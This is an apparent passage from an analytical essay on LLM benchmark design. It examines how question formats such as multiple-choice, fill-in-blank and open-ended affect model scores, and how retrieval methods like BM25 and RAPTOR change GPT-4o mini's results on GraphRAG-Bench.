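A more thorough design, called multitrait-multimethod, measures each of several abilities in several formats. Scores for one ability in two formats should agree more closely than scores for two abilities in one format. *Multitrait-Multimethod Comparisons of Selected and Constructed Response Assessments of Language Ability* applies this design to language tests. A textbook benchmark could use it by asking both recall and reasoning questions, like those about the cache, in two or three formats.

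### What happens when models lose the options

The results for students may not apply to models, which can be much better or worse than students at using clues in the answer options. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which multiple-choice and long-form questions often seemed to test different behaviour.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the answer options from questions in GPQA, a science test written by experts, and used five judge models to mark the answers. On the questions and 11 models that allowed a direct comparison, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%.

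Guessing probably explains most of the fall in the average score when the answer options are removed. Correcting the multiple-choice scores for guessing lowers the average to about 55%, only four points above the average without options. The best model's corrected score is 88%, still 11 points above its score without options. That model may have used the options to check its reasoning, or some questions may have become too vague without them.

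The researchers also found that 10 of 79 questions were answered incorrectly by all 18 models when given without options. When the same questions had options, almost none were missed by every model. Guessing would produce such a gap even without a difference in ability. If 18 models each guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is only 0.6% (0.75¹⁸).

Weaker models tend to lose more points when they have to answer in free text instead of choosing from options. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 11.0 points lower in free text than on multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini scored 21.3 points lower. Some of this pattern is expected, because a model that knows less has more questions it can get right by guessing. The gap also depended on the language, reaching 32 points for GPT-5 in Arabic. That is hard to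 explain if the gap measures a general difference between recognising an answer and producing one.

Multiple-choice scores also depend on whether a model sees the options before it finishes reasoning. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that large models did much better on multiple-choice questions than in free text if they could reason after seeing the options. If they had to finish reasoning first, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their free-text performance. A benchmark builder can therefore keep the multiple-choice format and remove much of the options' influence by showing them only after the model has finished reasoning. However, the researchers could convert only 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions to free text, so the results may not apply to the rest.

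Changing the question type can leave the ranking of models largely the same. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) converts open-ended questions about images into multiple-choice ones. On three datasets, the multiple-choice results had correlations of 0.85, 0.71 and 0.97 with a judge model's marks for the open-ended answers. Changing how the open-ended answers were marked mattered far more, since a rule-based program's marks had correlations of only 0.09, 0.19 and 0.00 with the judge's.

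Agreement on individual questions can be much weaker. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, includes some questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Five models' open-ended answers averaged 53.8 out of 100 on the questions they had got right as multiple-choice, and 34.1 on those they had got wrong. A random question from the first group has a better open-ended answer than a random question from the second about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the formats were unrelated.

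So choosing the right answer is weak evidence that a model can explain it. This is consistent with the high correlations between rankings, because luck on single questions averages out over a whole test. The 65% figure also stayed between 62% and 66% at every level of thinking the researchers tested, which suggests that format doesn't matter more when questions require harder thinking.

### Does a mix measure more?

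One question type can be harder than another without measuring a different ability. On CLR-Bench's leaderboard, models averaged 30 points less on fill-in-blank questions than on multiple-choice ones, yet the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.89 across the 40 models. The correlation is still 0.89 without the two Gemma models that scored below chance on multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice scores can therefore predict most of the differences between models on fill-in-blank questions.

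These scores give little support to the idea that fill-in-the-blank questions measure a separate kind of reasoning. They don't prove that the two question types measure one ability either, because the models range from very weak to among the best of 2024, and almost any two tests would rank such a varied group similarly. Open-ended scores correlate less closely with multiple-choice scores, at about 0.8, or 0.7 without the two Gemma models. Faulty marking may be part of the reason, since GPT-4o's open-ended score is implausibly low.

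A mix of question types is still useful. If a model is good at exploiting answer options, its lower scores on constructed-response questions will probably show it, and a marking fault in one type won't ruin the whole benchmark. But a builder who wants to measure reasoning more fully should vary what the questions demand. Two hundred recall questions in five types cover less reasoning than 200 multiple-choice questions that range from definitions to long calculations.

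### Giving GPT-4o mini the textbooks

GraphRAG-Bench contains another possible test of whether the question types measure different abilities. If they do, helping a model with one ability should raise its scores mainly on the matching type. Xiao and colleagues used nine graph-based methods and two older keyword methods, TF-IDF and BM25, to find passages in the 20 textbooks, then gave those passages to GPT-4o mini. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. RAPTOR, the best graph-based method, builds a tree by repeatedly grouping similar passages and summarising each group.

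| Question type | Model alone | With BM25 | With RAPTOR | Graph methods that raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-blank | 74.29% | 74.28% | 76.67% | 2 of 9 |
| Multiple-choice | 81.11% | 78.80% | 80.65% | 1 of 9 |
| Multi-select | 76.68% | 71.17% | 77.48% | 3 of 9 |
| True-or-false | 75.95% | 84.49% | 82.28% | 9 of 9 |
| Open-ended | 52.23% | 50.00% | 54.83% | 6 of 9 |
| All | 70.68% | 71.66% | 73.58% | 7 of 9 |

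These results don't fit the proposed abilities well. Multi-select questions are supposed to require evidence from linked concepts, which a graph should help find, but six of the nine graph methods lowered the score on them. The largest gains were on true-or-false questions, where both keyword methods beat every graph method. A likely reason is that many of these statements closely follow a textbook sentence, as the one about "unlimited fast memory" seems to. A keyword search would find that sentence.

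Xiao and colleagues explain the results by question type, suggesting that retrieved facts help a model verify statements, while loosely related passages distract it on multiple-choice questions. Both explanations are plausible, but subject may matter as much as type. All the graph methods lowered accuracy in mathematics, so a type with many mathematical questions would seem to benefit less from retrieval. Scores for each type within each subject would help separate the two effects.

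Some of the differences are also too small to explain. RAPTOR's loss of 0.46 points on multiple-choice questions is one question in 217 (175 right instead of 176). That net loss could come from a single changed answer or from many, such as 21 lost and 20 gained. Eight of the nine graph methods scored lower than the model alone on this type, but these results are not independent evidence of distraction because all nine methods share the same baseline. Their average loss is only 3.4 questions. If GPT-4o mini got three or four questions right by chance when it worked alone, every method would look worse.

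BM25's gain on true-or-false questions, from 240 to 267 right answers out of 316, is much more convincing. The chance variation in such a gain is roughly the square root of the number of questions whose result changed. GPT-4o mini got 76 wrong without BM25, so at most 125 results changed, which would happen if BM25 fixed all 76 and spoiled 49 others. The square root of 125 is about 11, and the gain of 27 is more than twice that. If fewer results changed, the evidence is even stronger.

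RAPTOR's overall gain of 2.9 points is 29.5 marks, of which 20 came from true-or-false questions. The gain is probably real, but the score may overstate how good RAPTOR is because it is the highest of nine graph methods. The nine averaged 71.64%, almost the same as BM25 (71.66%) and TF-IDF (71.71%). RAPTOR leads the runner-up, HippoRAG, by 9.5 marks, and chance alone could easily produce a lead of that size if their results differed on 100 questions. Publishing each system's answers would let readers count how many results differ.

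Even BM25's gain can't be credited to the true-or-false type itself. The unexplained gap between the true-or-false scores in CLR-Bench and GraphRAG-Bench suggests that a change in the prompt may matter as much as the retrieved passages. To check whether the question type matters, a builder could rewrite the statements as multiple-choice and fill-in-blank questions, then test the model on all three versions with and without BM25, using otherwise identical prompts. If BM25 helped about equally on every version, the gain would come from what the questions ask, but if it helped only on the true-or-false version, the question type would matter.
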